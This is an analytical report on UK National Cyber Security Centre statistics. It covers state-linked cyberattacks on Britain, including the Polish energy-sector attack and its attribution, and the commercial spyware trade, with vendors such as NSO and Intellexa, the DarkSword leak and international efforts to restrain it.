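Alternatively, the NCSC may have downgraded many incidents after reviewing them. Its staff grade attacks that are still under way, and some will turn out to be milder than they feared. If the April rate was provisional, at least 53 of the 133 incidents (40%) must later have dropped out of the top three categories. This could explain why the April rate and the final total disagree, but it would explain the fall from 204 only if the NCSC had corrected its grades less thoroughly the year before.

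A stricter standard for the whole of 2025–26 would explain more. In the three years before the doubling, between 17% and 21% of incidents were in the top three categories, and the 24% in 2025–26 is close to that range. The NCSC seems to have returned to its earlier practice after one unusual year. But a change in grading cannot be the full explanation, because it would not reduce the total number of incidents. Nationally significant incidents fell by 124 and the others rose by only 32, so the total fell by 92. The NCSC may have left more of the lesser cases to the police, or fewer cases may have needed its help.

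The NCSC might also have begun to count a wave of attacks through one flaw as a single incident, but that would have made little difference. Merging the 29 incidents from 2024–25 that involved three flaws into one incident per flaw would have reduced that year's total by only 26.

A real fall is plausible too. CPO Magazine reported that a very small set of attackers was behind the worst incidents of 2024–25. If so, a quiet year for a few groups could lower the total considerably. The attacks on the retailers and Jaguar Land Rover had also frightened companies, and certifications under Cyber Essentials, the government's scheme for basic precautions, rose by almost 20%. Martin reports that even in November 2026, when software makers were fixing record numbers of flaws, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

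Yet the NCSC did not present the year as a success. According to techUK, the central message of the 2026 review was that the threat had grown faster than the country's defences. If the agency had believed that serious attacks had fallen by three fifths, it would have had very good news for its tenth anniversary, but accounts of the launch show no sign of such an announcement. Its officials may have thought that the drop was partly due to how they counted attacks, or that it was temporary.

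No single cause explains all the numbers. Most likely, damaging attacks really did increase in 2024–25, and generous grading made the increase look larger. The next year was then quieter and grading was stricter, but the April speech reused an old average. The missing count of highly significant incidents would be a good test. If these incidents fell in proportion to the rest, there would have been about 7 in 2025–26, and the case for a real fall would be strong. If there were still about 18, the worst attacks would have continued at the same pace, and most of the drop would have been in Category 3, where grading matters most.

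## Who carries out the most serious attacks?

Horne told the Glasgow conference that most nationally significant incidents now come "directly or indirectly" from states, while criminals remain the most common threat to most organisations. Outsiders cannot check his claim about states because he gave no number, and press accounts of the NCSC's reviews contain no breakdown of these incidents by attacker. There is much better public evidence about individual Chinese and Russian operations, and some about Iran.

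### How both statements can be true

Nearly all organisations have money, or data that criminals can hold to ransom, but most have little that a foreign intelligence service wants. Intelligence services concentrate on targets such as ministries, telecoms networks and power companies, which are important enough that an attack on them can rank in the NCSC's top three categories. An attack on a small engineering firm ranks low however badly it hurts the owner. This helps to explain why so few reported ransomware attacks are classed as nationally significant.

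The way the NCSC finds its cases probably further increases the proportion that involve states. As part of GCHQ, it is well placed to detect foreign intelligence services on British networks, and it leaves most of the less serious crime to the police.

The Record wrote in April that the origin of the incidents had "shifted dramatically" towards states, but there is no published figure for the states' earlier share. In 2023–24, 76 of the 89 nationally significant incidents were not ransomware, so states may already have been behind most of them. According to CIR Magazine, the 2025 review linked many incidents to advanced groups that were either hostile states or capable criminals, but the magazine does not give separate figures for the two.

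The states' share could also have grown because criminals carried out fewer attacks after the ransomware wave of 2025, even if states did not increase theirs. A majority of the 80 incidents in the year to August 2026 could be as few as 41, which would have been only a fifth of the previous year's 204.

### What "indirectly" may cover

Several reporters left out Horne's word "indirectly". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber ‘Perfect Storm’ Driven by Tech Advances* says the incidents originate "directly from nation states", and Henrys's LBC article is headlined *Most nationally significant cyber attacks on UK ‘carried out by hostile states’*. Horne did not define "indirectly" in the passages that reporters quoted.

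Sanctions that Britain announced in July 2026, described in the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, are the best guide to what he may have meant. Ministers said that Russian intelligence agencies had tasked criminals with collecting intelligence, and that a unit of Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had worked with a company called IMPULS to recruit hackers from universities. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) adds self-proclaimed hacktivists to the list of helpers.

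Lumma Stealer, which also featured in the sanctions, is harder to classify. Criminals use this malicious software to steal passwords and other sensitive information from infected computers. The National Crime Agency counted at least 2,100 British victims in six months, and the government said Russia had used the stolen passwords for espionage. The criminals who infected the computers may not have known that a state would use what they stole. The spying is clearly state activity, but that doesn't justify calling every infection a state attack.

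At its broadest, "indirectly" would also include ransomware gangs that a government merely leaves alone. Horne probably didn't mean that, because he had just contrasted ransomware with the activity of states. If he did, the majority of attacks he linked to states would be much weaker evidence of what foreign governments are trying to do to Britain.

### China

Horne said China's intelligence and military agencies had "an eye-watering level of sophistication" and called the country a peer competitor in cyberspace. The NCSC's 2026 review says China gathers large amounts of information from Britain and elsewhere, which helps it train AI models and develop its own technology, according to a Ukrainian news report, Novyny.LIVE's *Росія та Китай посилять кібератаки за допомогою ШІ до 2028 року* ("Russia and China will step up cyberattacks with the help of AI by 2028").

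Private companies do some of this work. In December 2025 Britain sanctioned two Chinese technology companies for malicious activity against the UK and its allies. One of them, i-Soon, had attacked more than 80 government and private computer systems in various countries. Horne's word "indirectly" could well include attacks by contractors like i-Soon.

Western governments say China's second aim is to be ready for a war. Hackers break into the networks of essential services and stay there quietly so they can cause disruption later, which officials call pre-positioning. Horne's main example was Volt Typhoon, a campaign that Western governments have linked to the Chinese state. Its known targets were mostly American, although Computer Weekly's *Nation states responsible for ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks against UK* also mentions operators in Asia.

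At first, an intruder who plans to sabotage a network looks much like one who plans to spy on it. Investigators have to infer the purpose partly from the target. A water company, for example, holds few secrets that would interest a foreign government, so a state that breaks into one may be planning sabotage.

### Russia

According to Novyny.LIVE, the NCSC considers Russia the most brazen threat it faces. Horne said Russia was using techniques from the war in Ukraine against other states it considers hostile.

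Russian agencies have often exploited routers, the devices that direct traffic between networks. Anyone who controls a router can redirect its traffic, and many owners never update theirs. The GRU group APT28 redirected traffic this way in the password-stealing campaign that the NCSC exposed in April 2026. In July the NCSC and 18 partners from 12 countries warned that Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, was using flaws in routers to get into critical infrastructure networks.

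The best-documented Russian case is the attack on Poland's energy system on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather. Attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national incident response team. At the wind and solar farms, they damaged the devices that let the grid operator monitor and control each site. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, the attackers had been inside the network for a long time and had taken over privileged accounts. They tried to run a wiper, a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

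The British government said in July that the attack had failed but could have left 500,000 people without electricity. CERT Polska had described the danger at the large plant as a loss of heat. A few weeks later, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had partly succeeded at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The attack there shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Operators reacted quickly, and nobody lost heating.

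The attackers had reached the smaller plant through a private mobile data network of the kind companies use to connect remote equipment. A faulty configuration let any device on that network communicate with any other. CERT Polska knew of no earlier real attack that used this route, and it believes the same configuration is common in other countries. Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* reported that the NCSC had already warned British utilities in February about the attacks known at that point.

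There have been similar cases outside Poland. AP reported in April that Norway had linked Russia to a 2025 hack that affected the flow of water from a dam, and that Danish authorities had described a 2024 attack on a water company that left some houses without water.

### Iran

Horne said Iran was "almost certainly" using cyber activity to support the repression of people in Britain whom it sees as threats to the regime. A dissident's emails can reveal where they live and who helps them inside Iran. Horne named no victims in the passages that reporters quoted. Secrecy may protect the people concerned, but it leaves the public with little evidence beyond his statement.

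These attacks would barely affect the count of nationally significant incidents, because the NCSC's scale ranks an attack on an individual lowest, even if it endangers that person's life. Iran could therefore seriously threaten some people in Britain yet account for few of the incidents in Horne's majority.

The clearest recent example of a state-linked attack on a company is the March 2026 hack of Stryker, an American medical technology firm. Investigators tied the hackers to the Iranian state, according to Computer Weekly.

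China, Russia and Iran have all denied earlier British accusations of this kind, Reuters (2026) noted.

### How investigators attribute an attack

Investigators usually begin with the malicious programs the attackers left behind, the addresses of the servers they used, and records of what they did on the network. They compare this evidence with earlier attacks and group attacks that seem to share an operator. Security companies name the groups separately, so Cisco's Static Tundra is CrowdStrike's Berserk Bear and Microsoft's Ghost Blizzard. Governments can then use intercepted communications or human sources to connect a group to a particular agency or military unit, but they rarely publish this intelligence.

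A server's location proves little about who is behind an attack, because attackers often work through other people's machines. ESET, the Slovak company whose software blocked the wiper in the Polish case, found that one server belonged to a children's programming school in Vladivostok. The attackers had probably broken into that server too.

Experts disagreed about which Russian agency was responsible for the Polish attack. CERT Polska focused on the servers and routers that the attackers had used to get in, steal data and deploy the wiper. These overlapped heavily with the infrastructure of Static Tundra, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as linked to the FSB's Centre 16. ESET looked mainly at the wiper and how the attackers spread it. It found similarities to the work of Sandworm, a GRU group that caused power cuts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and attributed the attack to Sandworm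 with "medium confidence". The security firm Dragos reached the same conclusion.

CERT Polska also compared the wiper with Sandworm's older tools and judged the resemblance too weak to identify the author, but it could not rule out Sandworm's involvement. A second destructive program did not help identify the attackers, because an AI model had probably written most of it and it had no distinctive features.

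Both attributions could be partly right. ESET had not seen how the attackers first got in, and it acknowledged that another group might have gained access for them. In 2025 it had seen one group break into Ukrainian networks and then pass the targets to Sandworm. Britain and the EU named only Centre 16 when they assigned blame in July 2026. All the parties agreed that the attackers were Russian, and Horne's claim about states does not depend on which Russian group was responsible.

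British officials must be highly confident before they publicly accuse a state of a cyberattack. In 2022 senior NCSC staff said that attribution required 95% to 100% confidence, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government*. Ministers then decide whether an accusation would serve the national interest. The UK government calls this a "political decision" and weighs the NCSC's technical assessment alongside matters such as relations with the country concerned. For example, in the government's 2018 *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the NCSC assessed that the GRU was almost certainly responsible for a series of attacks, and the government then judged that the Kremlin was responsible.

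Horne's claim about the majority of attacks almost certainly rests on a lower standard of evidence than the formal accusation over Poland. The NCSC would have had to judge who was behind dozens of incidents within months, many of them still under investigation, and Britain has publicly blamed states for only a few. These working judgements may well be right, but nobody can test Horne's figure as they can CERT Polska's conclusions, because CERT Polska released its malware samples for others to examine.

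A cybersecurity agency can publish a breakdown by attacker without giving away secrets, as New Zealand's NCSC does every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, it gave specialist support in 90 incidents and judged that 23% were probably linked to states. This doesn't contradict Horne, because New Zealand classed only four incidents that quarter as "significant" and none as more serious.

### The figure for critical infrastructure

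Horne gave a percentage for a different set of incidents in his RUSI lecture on 17 June 2026. He said the NCSC believed that about 75% of the 200 or more incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its "supporting ecosystem", or roughly 150, had links to states.

The headline of Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) wrongly attributes all 200 incidents to states and gives the wrong period. Some had no known link to a state, and the incidents took place over twelve months. Professional Security and Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns* (2026) both give the period as June 2025 to May 2026. RUSI itself refers to "the year to May 2026", which somebody probably took to mean the calendar year so far. Five months would also be hard to reconcile with the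 NCSC's caseload. The NCSC handled 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August 2026, so attacks on infrastructure from January to May would have made up about 60% of them.

Horne's figure of 200 can exceed the 80 nationally significant incidents because it has no severity threshold. It also covers three months of the previous reporting year, but they explain only part of the gap. At the rough rate of five a week estimated earlier, those months would have added about 65 nationally significant incidents to the following year's 80, for a total of about 145. Even if all of them had hit infrastructure, at least 55 of the 200 must have ranked below nationally significant.

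Many attacks probably ranked lower because the NCSC caught them early. Horne said the agency was regularly finding and stopping breaches "before their intent becomes clear", according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. Early signs of activity against a large organisation belong in Category 5. The "supporting ecosystem" presumably also includes suppliers, some of which will be small firms.

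The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) treats the 75% figure as further detail on what Horne said in April. The figure is consistent with the April claim but does not confirm it. Infrastructure probably attracts the most state activity, so the share among all nationally significant incidents could be much lower. The figure also covers only the infrastructure attacks that the NCSC found out about and chose to manage.

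### Attacks in a conflict

Horne warned in April that victims of hacktivist attacks "at scale" in a conflict would not be able to recover by paying a ransom. Ransomware usually scrambles a victim's files, and the criminals offer to sell the digital key that restores them. A wiper destroys the files, so there is no key to buy. The wiper used in the Polish attack overwrote files with random data, but only parts of the larger ones, to save time. In January 2024 attackers used an earlier wiper at a Ukrainian energy company and left what looked like a ransom note, but ESET found that the Bitcoin address in it did not exist. A company hit by a wiper has to rebuild its systems from backups, if the attackers have not reached those too.

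Small attacks of this sort have already happened in Europe, but attacks "at scale" are a forecast. The attackers in the Polish case prepared for a long time, and security software still appears to have stopped three versions of their wiper in one day. To hit hundreds of British companies at once, an enemy would need to break into many of them beforehand, which is why officials worry so much about pre-positioning, or go through a shared supplier. Sandworm used a supplier in 2017, when it spread a wiper called NotPetya by compromising the maker of a Ukrainian accounting program.

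It is less clear that hacktivists could carry out such attacks without a government's help. A commentator quoted in TechRepublic's *NCSC Warns of Increased Russian Hacktivist Threat to UK Online Services* expected them to attack infrastructure more often and with greater physical effects. But Sweden said the pro-Russian group it blamed for an attack on a heating plant had links to Russia's security and intelligence services. In a war, "hacktivist" might often be a convenient label for people working with a state.

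Some in the industry welcomed the emphasis on states. James Neilson of OPSWAT, which sells protection for industrial systems, told ITPro that most businesses had underestimated the threat to infrastructure until the NCSC released its figures. Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group was more guarded. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the states threatening Britain had very different goals, which made them hard to compare.

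Others put more weight on the victims' defences. In its 2026 review, the NCSC called on the country to look "not at our attackers, but at ourselves", and techUK reports that even state-linked intruders often got in through flaws that already had patches. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Sam Thornton of the security firm Bridewell told the site it was frustrating that default passwords were still being discussed. Computer Weekly describes the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, the most expensive Britain has suffered, as ransomware.

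For most companies, knowing that a state might attack them changes little about how to keep intruders out, but it matters more for how they plan to recover. A plan to pay a ransom, or to have an insurer pay it, won't help against a wiper, which is malware that destroys data.

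## What have about 100 countries bought, and how sure is the count?

Few governments have hackers as good as China's or Russia's, but many can buy tools with similar capabilities from private companies. In April 2026 the NCSC estimated that about 100 countries had bought such tools, compared with more than 80 in 2023. The estimate is plausible, but nobody outside government can check it, and it includes every country that has bought the tools, whatever it did with them. No published evidence connects these purchases to the serious incidents that the NCSC counts in Britain.

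### What the companies sell

The best-known products are spyware for phones: Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, Predator from a network of companies called Intellexa, and Graphite from Paragon, another firm founded in Israel. The NCSC described the wider trade in an assessment published at the CYBERUK conference in Belfast in April 2023. Digital Watch's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services* lists the main categories: hacking as a service, hackers for hire, and the sale of components such as zero-day exploits.

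A government that buys hacking as a service gets a complete system that the vendor maintains. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, divides the vendor's work into stages that include writing the spyware, running the servers that control it, managing operations, and training and supporting the customer. A police force or intelligence agency with no skilled hackers of its own can therefore start monitoring phones soon after signing a contract.

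Hackers for hire break into accounts or networks that a client chooses. The NCSC considered them a particular danger to companies, because a business could pay them to steal a rival's secrets. It also thought the money might tempt state employees and contractors to take such work, according to Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 23* (2023).

The trade in zero-days supplies the other two. A researcher who finds an unknown flaw in a phone's software can report it to the maker or sell it. The main buyers are states and the companies that sell hacking tools to states, according to Hi-Network's *UK NCSC warns about the proliferation of commercial cyber tools and services*.

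Some companies in this business do entirely legal work. Organisations hire "red teams" to attack their networks and report the weak points. The UK government's *Commercial offensive cyber capabilities* draws on interviews with 18 companies about how the sector is adopting new technology. But the same tools can serve criminals, and Computer Weekly gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate testing product that malicious hackers also use. "Commercial hacking tools" is therefore a loose category, and the number of buyers depends on which tools the count includes.

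The market is also hard to map. DFRLab's *Mythical Beasts* (2024) traced connections between 435 entities in 42 countries, but these include investors, holding companies and individuals, so the number of firms that make spyware is much smaller. Researchers have to look at ownership to understand sellers such as Intellexa, which the Atlantic Council's *Markets Matter* (2024) describes in three layers: a corporate group, an alliance of vendors, and a wider consortium that deals with suppliers and customers. A government that blacklists one company in such a network may leave the rest free to trade.

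### How a sale becomes an intrusion

A vendor usually needs its own government's permission to export spyware. The Cipher Brief's *Spyware for Sale* reports that both NSO and FinFisher, a German competitor, needed such permits. It also reports that FinFisher offered its product to Egypt for €280,000 in 2010, and that Pegasus later sold for more than $1 million. Prices have since risen, or at least richer customers pay more. In an American court case, an NSO executive testified that European governments' standard price between 2018 and 2020 was $7 million for the ability to hack 15 phones at a time.

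The vendor needs an exploit that works on the target's phone. The University of Toronto's Munk School says phones offer plenty of opportunities because their apps often contain flaws and the companies that make them tend to put new products ahead of security. When Apple or Google learns of a flaw and patches it, the vendor has to find or buy another exploit, which is one reason customers pay for continuing support.

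The customer then has to get the exploit onto the phone. The older method is to send a message with a link and hope the target opens it. Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates, exposed Pegasus by forwarding a suspicious text of this kind to Citizen Lab, a research group at the Munk School that investigates spyware. A "zero-click" attack doesn't require the target to do anything. Phones automatically process some of what they receive, such as incoming calls or images, and a flaw in the software that processes them can let the attacker in.

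Once installed, the spyware can copy messages, photos and contacts, track the phone's location and turn on its microphone. Encrypted messaging apps offer little protection, because the spyware reads messages on the phone, where they are no longer encrypted. It sends the data back through a chain of servers that hides who the customer is. Investigators can often identify the product on a phone but not the government using it.

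### Where the two counts come from

The NCSC said in its 2023 assessment that more than 80 countries had bought spyware over the previous decade. The assessment drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public sources, according to The Record's *More than 80 countries have purchased spyware, British cyber agency warns*. In *From the cyber proliferation threat all the way to Pall Mall*, NCSC team leader Annabel W later described the difficulties. Her colleagues had to judge a threat when the developer, seller or investor might be several steps away from the attack. They also had to decide whether "capability" meant how sophisticated a product was, how well it worked, who had it, or how easily others could get it, and they ended up considering all four.

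It isn't clear exactly which purchases the count of 80 countries covers. In Hi-Network's account, the countries had bought spyware from hacking-as-a-service companies, so a government that had only paid freelance hackers would not count. IET's *Proliferation of hackers for hire risks UK cyber security agency says* includes both spyware buyers and governments that paid freelance hackers in the figure.

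Less is known about the figure of 100. In the April briefing, the NCSC said the figure suggested that the technology was becoming easier to acquire, according to UNN's *Britain believes 100 countries have cyberattack technologies*. Press accounts give no period, list of countries or method for the count. The NCSC probably used the same kinds of evidence as in 2023.

SC Media wrongly dated the earlier estimate to "last year", which would mean about 20 countries had become customers in twelve months. SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End as 100 Nations Gain Hacking* (2026) and Ámbito's *Alertan por la capacidad de gobiernos de acceder a software espía comercial* both give the correct date, 2023. Twenty new buyers over three years is about seven a year, compared with about eight a year if all of the first 80 bought for the first time in the decade before the assessment. So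 the two figures don't show new countries entering the market faster than before.

The size of the increase is uncertain because both numbers are vague. If "more than 80" meant 88 and "about 100" meant 96, the increase was only eight countries. If they meant 81 and 104, it was 23. The claim that more than half the world's countries have these tools also depends on the exact count. There are about 195 countries, so at least 98 must have the tools for the claim to be true.

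Other researchers' figures roughly support the NCSC's. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found that at least 65 countries, over a third of the world's total, bought spyware or similar technology between 2011 and 2023, according to SMEX (2025), a digital rights group in Lebanon. Its total is lower than the NCSC's even though it also counted digital forensics, such as tools for extracting data from phones the police have seized. Secret intelligence available to the NCSC could easily explain the difference. Citizen Lab's work also makes the totals believable, because in 2018 it identified 36 separate operators of Pegasus alone, although some may have been agencies of the same country.

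The estimate of 80 countries can look better supported than it is because so many people repeat it. For example, the Atlantic Council writes that at least 80 of the world's 195 countries are known to have bought spyware, but its source is The Record's article about the NCSC's assessment.

A count of all the countries that have ever bought hacking tools cannot fall unless someone corrects a mistake. If the NCSC kept its original starting date, the 2026 figure covers about thirteen years of purchases and would have stayed above 80 even if every government had stopped buying in 2023. If the agency counted only the last ten years, countries that last bought in about 2014 would have dropped out, and reaching 100 would be stronger evidence of a growing market. The NCSC could settle this by publishing the number of countries that bought hacking tools in the past year.

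### Why a buyer may not be a threat to Britain

Some of the 100 countries probably can't use what they bought. Licences run out, patches disable exploits, and vendors go out of business, as FinFisher did in 2022. Vendors also drop customers. NSO said during the American court case that it had cut off ten governments for abusing Pegasus. Italy would still be on any list of countries that had bought spyware, although its relationship with Paragon ended in 2025 after a scandal over the surveillance of journalists and activists. Italy and Paragon disagreed about who ended it.

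Others may be unable to use their tools against people in Britain. According to the testimony about NSO's prices, customers paid an extra $1 million to $2 million to hack phones outside their own country. The Guardian reported in 2021 that NSO had changed Pegasus so that its foreign customers could no longer target British phone numbers. That restriction applied to only one company's product, and the company could lift it, but it shows that a government with a working licence cannot necessarily hack any phone it likes.

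The total also includes countries that have no wish to attack Britain. In 2023 the NCSC accepted that some buyers had used the tools for legitimate law enforcement. Without a list of the countries, we can't know how many of the 100 are allies, neutral countries or opponents.

The count is an especially poor guide to the threat from China and Russia, the states that worry British officials most. Chatham House (2024) explains that many governments buy intrusion tools instead of developing and maintaining their own, but China and Russia already have large hacking forces. The purchases matter more for countries that would otherwise have little ability to hack anyone.

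Foreign governments have nevertheless used commercial spyware against people in Britain. In January 2026 a British court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than $4 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi-born activist in London. The court found the Saudi government responsible for infecting his phone with Pegasus and for an assault on him, according to Freedom House's *TNR Watch* (2026). In 2021 the High Court found that agents of the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus to hack the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers.

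Citizen Lab apparently found Pegasus spyware in the office of Boris Johnson, then the UK Prime Minister, and suspected an operator linked to the United Arab Emirates (Segal, 2022, *Cyber Week in Review*).

All three cases involve Gulf states that Britain treats as partners, rather than China, Russia or Iran, the countries Horne named in his speech. If these cases are typical, bought spyware gives Britain a different and more diplomatically awkward problem than the state attacks he described.

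### Have the targets changed?

The NCSC said bankers and wealthy executives were increasingly among the targets, but press accounts of the April briefing give no numbers for this. The NCSC's 2023 assessment listed journalists, human rights activists, dissidents, political opponents and foreign officials as victims of the tools, and warned separately that hackers for hire could spy on companies.

There is some outside evidence that business people are among the victims. In February 2025 iVerify, an American company that sells spyware-detection software, reported finding 11 new Pegasus infections in checks of about 18,000 phones, with victims in finance, property and logistics as well as government. In October 2025 Italian media reported that WhatsApp had warned Francesco Gaetano Caltagirone, a billionaire with large holdings in Italian finance, that he was a target of Paragon's spyware. Such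 a warning means someone tried to hack a phone, but not necessarily that they succeeded.

The best-documented cases still mostly involve journalists and activists. In June 2025 Citizen Lab published forensic evidence that a zero-click attack had infected the iPhones of two journalists in Europe with Graphite. In December Amnesty International reported an attempt to infect a human rights lawyer's phone in Pakistan with Predator, and in February 2026 it reported that Predator had infected a journalist's phone in Angola. Google said in December 2025 that it was warning several hundred account holders, in countries including Pakistan, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, that Intellexa's customers had targeted them.

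These findings depend heavily on whose phones get checked. Citizen Lab and Amnesty mainly help journalists, lawyers and activists, while iVerify sells to companies, so each is most likely to find victims among the people it serves. A bank that discovers spyware on its chief executive's phone has good reasons to keep quiet, whereas an activist often wants publicity. Public cases therefore probably understate how many executives' phones have been infected, and they aren't enough to tell whether that number is growing.

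The NCSC may have better evidence from intelligence or from companies that asked for its help. Public evidence confirms that the targets include wealthy business people, as the NCSC said, but doesn't confirm the increase it claimed. The range of targets also began to widen before 2026. Princess Haya's lawyers, who were neither journalists nor dissidents, were targeted in 2020 because of a family court case.

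### DarkSword

In March 2026 someone posted DarkSword, a set of exploits for breaking into iPhones and iPads, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SOFX describes it as an exploit chain built on several zero-days. In a chain, each exploit gives the attacker more access until the last one gives control of the device. Google's Threat Intelligence Group had already identified DarkSword and found that several spyware vendors and suspected state hackers were using it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

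The leak gave anyone who could adapt the code something governments normally pay large sums for. The code worked only on devices without the latest security updates, according to Ámbito, but the owners of some older devices may not have known they were at risk.

SC Media cites the leak as evidence that Britain faces a threat from criminals who obtain these tools as well as from foreign governments. The leak is good evidence that criminals could obtain them, but it doesn't show how many people hacked a phone with the leaked code or whether any victims were British. Someone who downloads an exploit also lacks the servers, updates and technical support that come with a contract, and Apple can permanently block the published version on any phone whose owner installs the patch.

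The case also shows a gap in the NCSC's count, which covers only states that paid for hacking tools. It would leave out a criminal gang or a government that copied DarkSword for free. 100 could therefore be too low as an estimate of who has access to commercial hacking tools, even though some of the countries it includes can no longer use theirs.

### The argument over lawful use

Governments usually defend spyware as a tool against terrorists and serious criminals. Suspects use encrypted apps, so the police learn little from intercepting their messages and may have to hack a phone to read them. A small country can't easily build spyware itself, so if it couldn't buy any, its police would have to do without or rely on a larger ally. Buying can also allow some control over how spyware is used, because a vendor can limit what a customer does with it or end the customer's access.

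Rights groups reply that these safeguards have failed. SMEX points out that researchers have repeatedly documented customers using the tools to identify and suppress critics, although vendors typically claim to sell only to governments with "legitimate" reasons. Chatham House concludes that states frequently use the tools in ways that violate human rights law. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at Citizen Lab, said government spyware should be treated "like the threat to democracy and elections that it is" (Citizen Lab, *Why a Lot of People are Getting Hacked by Government Spyware*, 2025).

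Secrecy makes the disagreement hard to resolve. Police rarely reveal that spyware helped them catch someone, and Citizen Lab seldom examines the suspects' phones, so the public hears far more about abuses than about successful investigations. But secrecy also keeps courts and parliaments from discovering most abuses. Governments that want to keep their spyware could publish how often they use it and against what kinds of crime. Until they do, the rights groups have the better evidence, at least about countries with weak courts.

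People who accept lawful use of the tools want rules on who may buy them and how, while some campaigners want the tools banned. Western governments have chosen rules, partly because many of them buy the tools themselves.

### Attempts to restrain the trade

In March 2023 the UK, the United States and nine other governments issued a joint statement on the need to tackle commercial spyware. President Biden had just signed an executive order that banned American federal agencies from using commercial spyware that could threaten US security or that foreign governments had already misused. Vendors risked losing a very rich customer, though the order did not prohibit spyware in general.

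The UK and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 at a conference of governments, technology companies, investors and campaigners. The declaration from that meeting is based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. In April 2025 the participants followed it with a voluntary code of practice, with no penalties, on how governments should regulate the industry and use its products.

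The code has had little visible effect so far. A study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine and the Ukrainian parliament found little evidence that any country had changed its behaviour after signing, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). Spyware companies or their infrastructure were still present in seven of the signatory countries, including the United States, France and Germany. The Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, also cites a forecast that the market will triple by 2033. The code aims to regulate the trade, so a company's presence alone doesn't break it, and a year is a short time to change national laws. Still, the NCSC had predicted in 2023 that oversight of the sector would "almost certainly lack international consensus" and be difficult to enforce.

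Governments have mixed motives about this trade. RUSI's *State Permissive Behaviours and Commercial Offensive-Cyber Proliferation* examines how states help it spread, including by trying to develop a skilled cyber workforce and through the industry's ties to defence companies. A country that wants good hackers for its own agencies has a reason to tolerate the firms that train and employ them.

American sanctions put more direct pressure on the vendors. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO in 2021, and in March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with Intellexa, cutting them off from the American financial system. These measures made business harder for both vendors, but Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still operating and using new zero-days.

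The United States has since relaxed some of the pressure. In August 2025 its immigration enforcement agency revived a $2 million contract with Paragon that the Biden administration had paused. American investors took control of NSO that October, and in December the Treasury removed three people linked to Intellexa from its sanctions list. Vendors may now have more hope of winning American customers, which weakens one of their best incentives not to sell to abusive governments.

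In 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO in California for using a flaw in the app's calling function to send Pegasus to about 1,400 devices. A judge found NSO liable in December 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages and $444,719 in compensation. In October 2025 the judge cut the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, but also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users. NSO appealed.

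The order could hurt NSO more than the damages. A single European contract, at the price NSO's executive gave in court, would more than cover the reduced award. But WhatsApp has billions of users, and losing it as a way into phones would make Pegasus less useful to every customer. The case also forced NSO to reveal prices and practices it had kept secret for years, though it did not stop governments from buying other companies' products.

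The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the industry kept growing despite scandals, partly because of strong demand from governments and private customers. The restraints adopted since then have raised costs for a few well-known vendors but have not reduced that demand.

### Is there a link to the count of serious incidents?

The NCSC has suggested a connection several times without giving an example. The foreword to its NCSC (2024) review warned that advanced intrusion tools were "lowering the barrier for entry to criminals and states alike". The 2025 review, as quoted by The Independent, said that states were "aided by an evolving cyber intrusion sector" and reported the record number of nationally significant incidents in the next sentence. Readers could easily infer that the intrusion sector had helped cause the record.

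Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (2025) likewise listed commercial tools, ransomware and AI among the forces reshaping the threats to Britain. After the Politico briefing, SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks* went further, claiming that the spread of these tools had "fundamentally altered the threat calculus" for operators of critical infrastructure. It cited no attack on infrastructure that used them.

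The known details of the incidents point to other causes. The flaws that CPO Magazine linked to 29 of the incidents handled in 2024–25 were in products that companies use to run their networks and share documents, whereas Pegasus, Predator and Graphite break into phones. According to techUK, most successful attacks in 2025–26 still relied on familiar weaknesses. An attacker who can get in that way doesn't need to pay millions of dollars for a zero-day.

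The count also leaves out most spyware cases, such as the hacking of Ghanem al-Masarir's phone, because attacks on individuals rank lowest on the NCSC's scale. Spyware in the Prime Minister's office would probably be included because it threatens central government, but a few such cases a year could not explain a rise of 115.

The number of countries that have bought tools also grew too slowly to be a likely cause of the sudden doubling in serious incidents. It rose by only about seven a year between 2023 and 2026, and that growth can't explain why incidents then fell.

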